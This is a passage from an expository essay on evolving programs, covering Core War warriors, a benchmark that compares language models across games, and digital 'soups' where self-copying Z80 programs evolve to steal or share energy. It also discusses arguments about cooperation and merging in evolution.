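The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Behaviour also changed more slowly in later rounds of each run, partly because the newest champion has less influence as the archive grows, but that effect would not make separate runs resemble each other. The shared language model might make them similar, since its tendencies influenced the changes in all 96 runs, but one would then expect the code to converge as well.

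### Why breadth in one game is still narrow

A warrior that beats many unfamiliar opponents has made something close to global progress in Core War, but nobody tested whether its skill transfers to anything else. Redcode, the game's language, can in principle express any computation, but the evolved warriors only fight. The best ones tended to start many processes and use little memory. Like a thick shell, this made them hard to kill without requiring much information processing.

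The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, did not learn from the contest either. Its knowledge of programming came from human text.

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write good programs for one game also write them for others. Eight language models wrote and revised programs that competed in six games, including Core War and poker. In a further test, some of the models revised their programs against a ladder of 264 human-written Core War warriors, moving up only after beating the current opponent. The ratings below come from matches between models, with 1,200 as the baseline.

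| Model | Core War rating | Poker rating | Highest step beaten on the human ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 1248 | 205 of 264 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 1599 | 201 of 264 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 978 | 233 of 264 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 1429 | 260 of 264 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the eight at Core War but only fourth at poker. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating, yet it climbed furthest up the human ladder. Even within one game, success against one set of opponents poorly predicted success against another. The ladder also gave models several chances to revise their code against an opponent that never changed, which may require a different skill from competing with a rival that is also revising its code.

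The ladder results are far better than GPT-4.1 mini's 1.7%, but those warriors came from a single attempt with no feedback.

Yang and colleagues also let three models read their opponent's code from the previous round of Core War. GPT-5 looked at it in 12.8% of rounds and won 74.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99.3% and won 53.2%. Information about a rival should help in an arms race only if a competitor can turn it into a counter-strategy, and these models seem to have been bad at that.

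### Copying without a designer

Warriors in Core War can copy themselves, but they do not have to reproduce to win. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, programs competed only to reproduce. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), cooperative relationships evolved in Tierra, as did parasites that ran their neighbours' code, but Ray had written the first self-copying program himself.

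Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, removed that starting point. They filled a "soup" with random strings of code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as one program and separated them. The code could alter itself and its partner while it ran. Nobody scored the programs, but eventually one appeared that copied itself over its partners, and its copies took over the soup.

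Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added an energy budget and an opportunity for theft. Their soup held 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes long, in the machine code of the Z80 processor. In each period, or epoch, every program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. The two programs formed a loop of 64 bytes, and each could read and write anywhere on it. Every instruction used one unit of energy, and the chance that a program would run the next instruction was

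own energy / (own energy + partner's energy)

A program with 200 units therefore acts about twice as often as a partner with 100. At the end of the epoch, the loop splits back into two programs, which keep any energy they have left, up to 255 units. The efficient copier that Jha and colleagues wrote by hand needed only 11 bytes, so a program could copy itself and still have some of its 24 units left.

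The added instruction, STEAL, takes energy from a program's partner but transfers only part of it to the program. In the main experiments, the program received 80% of the energy taken and the rest was lost.

### Why stealing pays and still fails

With an energy supply of 24, a copying cost of 11 and a theft of 16 units at 80% efficiency, the changes in a program's energy are:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
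|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals | 24 − 11 + (0.8 × 16) = 25.8 | 24 − 11 − 16 + (0.8 × 16) = 9.8 |

Stealing brings in 12.8 extra units whatever the partner does, but two thieves get 9.8 each instead of 13. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which simulated neural networks had evolved to cooperate by remembering their partner's last move. These programs remembered nothing about earlier partners and met new ones at random, which normally lets defectors take over. But in ten runs of six million epochs, stealing fell to low levels.

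Jha and colleagues give several reasons. Programs that do not steal build up savings over many epochs, and these savings let them act more often when they meet a thief. Thieves can also run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. The table assumes one theft per meeting, but a thief might steal each time it writes a byte. In a simplified version of the model, a pair with no savings runs out before the copy is complete if

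2 × energy supply < copying cost × (1 + (1 − efficiency) × theft)

For a theft of 16, the right-hand side is 11 × (1 + 0.2 × 16) = 46.2, just below the 48 units the pair has. For a theft of 24, it is 63.8, so the thief fails because it tried to steal too much.

But starvation cannot be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues also made stealing easier to evolve and tried six sizes of theft, from 4 to 64 units, at four levels of efficiency. When thieves received 25% of the energy they stole, the rule predicts starvation at five of the six sizes. When they received 95%, it predicts starvation at none. Yet thieves made up 21% of the population at 25% efficiency and 20% at 95%. They were a minority in these tests but not rare, and their share was larger with the largest thefts (30%) than with the smallest (11%).

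The timing of reproduction may matter more. In a simpler model with 1,000 agents, Jha and colleagues had each pair play a prisoner's dilemma, then replaced one agent with a copy of the other. The agent with more energy was more likely to be copied. Suppose a thief and a non-thief both start with 10 units, and the thief gains 3.5 while the other loses 2. If the odds depend on their energy after the game, the thief's chance of being copied is 13.5 / (13.5 + 8) = 63%. If the odds depend on their energy before the game, its chance is 50%, and agents that have gained from cooperation tend to start later games with more energy.

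Thieves took over when energy was compared after the game, even though stealing destroyed energy, but agents that did not steal took over when energy was compared before the game. When the timing of the comparison could also evolve, the agents that did not steal won as long as two thieves gained no energy from meeting each other. In the soup of Z80 programs, a copier can likewise begin overwriting its partner before the partner has finished stealing.

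In one recorded fight, a non-stealing program with 200 units met a thief with 157. The thief stole first, and the other program then wrote over the first bytes of the thief's code. The thief stole again and took the lead, with 179 units to 165, but its code then looped back to the beginning, where the STEAL instruction had been overwritten. The non-stealing program eventually replaced the thief with a copy of itself. This single fight shows that overwriting a thief's code can work as a defence, but not how often it does.

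Stealing could also succeed under different rules. Jha and colleagues tried a version in which the program with more energy always went first, programs could share energy as well as steal it, and only those with fewer than 128 units received the regular supply. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population under one method of deducting energy for instructions, but sharing spread instead under another.

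### What neighbours add

The programs in the main experiment could meet partners from anywhere in the soup. Jha and colleagues also placed them on a grid where each could meet only its four nearest neighbours. Stealing stayed low in both arrangements, but the populations on the grid scored higher on a measure of complexity and their programs were more alike.

The measure is how much further a compression program can shrink the whole soup than the frequencies of single bytes alone would allow. A high score means that the soup contains repeated patterns, such as many copies of one program, whether or not that program is complicated. If all 16,384 programs were copies of a single string of 32 different random bytes, the score would be close to 5 bits per byte, though the code might do nothing useful. Some of the gain on the grid may therefore come from greater uniformity, which is to be expected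 when copies settle next to each other.

Neighbours mattered more when some places received much more energy than others. In that case, populations with random partners remained simple and poor in energy. On the grid, efficient copiers evolved first in the rich areas and then spread into the poor ones.

Arithmetic gives a clearer sign of what the programs could do. In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and they could earn more by solving sums. Each could work alone by adding a constant to its own number, or solve a joint task by adding its number to its partner's. The rewards formed another dilemma:

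| | Partner solves the joint task | Partner solves its solo task |
|---|---|---|
| Program solves the joint task | 144 | 48 |
| Program solves its solo task | 168 | 120 |

The programs came to favour the joint task, and those on the grid solved it more often. Stealing rose as more complicated code evolved, then fell again. Programs solved fewer sums when free energy was more plentiful, so scarcity helped this ability evolve. They did much worse at the joint task when they had to work out how to pass on their numbers. Adding two numbers is a small achievement, but the programs had started as random bytes, and the task required them to do something other than fight.

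### Merging as an alternative to arms races

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who worked on both *Computational Life* and the theft experiment, thinks cooperation has done more than competition to make life complex. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that random mutation and natural selection are only half of evolution. He argues that the creative half is symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a more complex one. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that this process was key to the evolution of cells.

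His argument treats living things as computers. Two computers that begin to cooperate form a parallel computer, which can do more than either alone, and further mergers add more parallel parts. This process should produce things like nervous systems, in which many neurons work at once. Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025) describes the digital version, in which small self-copying programs merge into larger and larger ones.

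Agüera y Arcas extends the idea to brains. He dates the explosion in human intelligence to when people formed societies, and points out that no individual could transplant an organ or travel to the moon alone. Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?* also connects cooperation to the relationship between group size and brain size in highly social animals. On this view, animals benefit from predicting each other mainly because it helps them work together. The same relationship would fit the Machiavellian account equally well.

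The theft experiment supports the claim about cooperation better than the claim about merging. It showed that programs can evolve, without memory, to leave each other's energy alone, and can learn to favour a joint task. But every program remained 32 bytes long, and none joined another to form a larger unit. Jha and colleagues leave open whether mixing two partners' code gives the resulting program any advantage.

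Newer work on self-copying programs also weakens the case for merging. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) asked in *BFF*, which Agüera y Arcas co-authored, whether programs need to interact for the first self-copier to appear. They built a detector for self-copiers and counted how many programs they had to test before finding one. The programs were 64 bytes long and used a language with only a few working instructions.

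| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction between pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that interacting programs wrote | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps to line up copies counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

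Interaction outperformed a completely uniform search by a factor of about six, but did worse than random bytes with a better mix of instructions. The researchers chose that mix knowing which bytes did something, which gave the random search a considerable advantage, but it still found self-copiers without any programs interacting. Gradual random changes also worked faster than interaction with the best mix, even when they altered only one byte in 200 at a time.

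Knierim and colleagues then limited merging directly. They defined a merger as a copying step that joins bytes that no earlier step had copied together, and cancelled interactions in which too many mergers built on one another. Self-copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under strict limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Merging was therefore not needed for self-copying to arise in this system. Knierim and colleagues still think living things benefit greatly from recombining genes, but they no longer consider these programs a good model of how that works.

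### Cooperators that overwrite their partners

Jha and colleagues call a program a cooperator if it copies itself without stealing. They acknowledge that a cooperator still does harm, because it copies itself over its partner's code. The soup always has 16,384 places, so a program can spread only by taking places from others, and this competition for space continued even as competition for energy became milder.

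Not stealing may also be a way for a program to save energy for its own offspring. In the formal model, a new copy keeps whatever energy remains in the place it has taken over. A thief that takes 16 units and then overwrites its victim gains 12.8, but its offspring starts with 16 fewer, so together they are 3.2 units worse off than if the parent had not stolen. A thief gains overall only if the extra energy helps it win a fight it would otherwise lose, or if it would have failed to overwrite its partner anyway.
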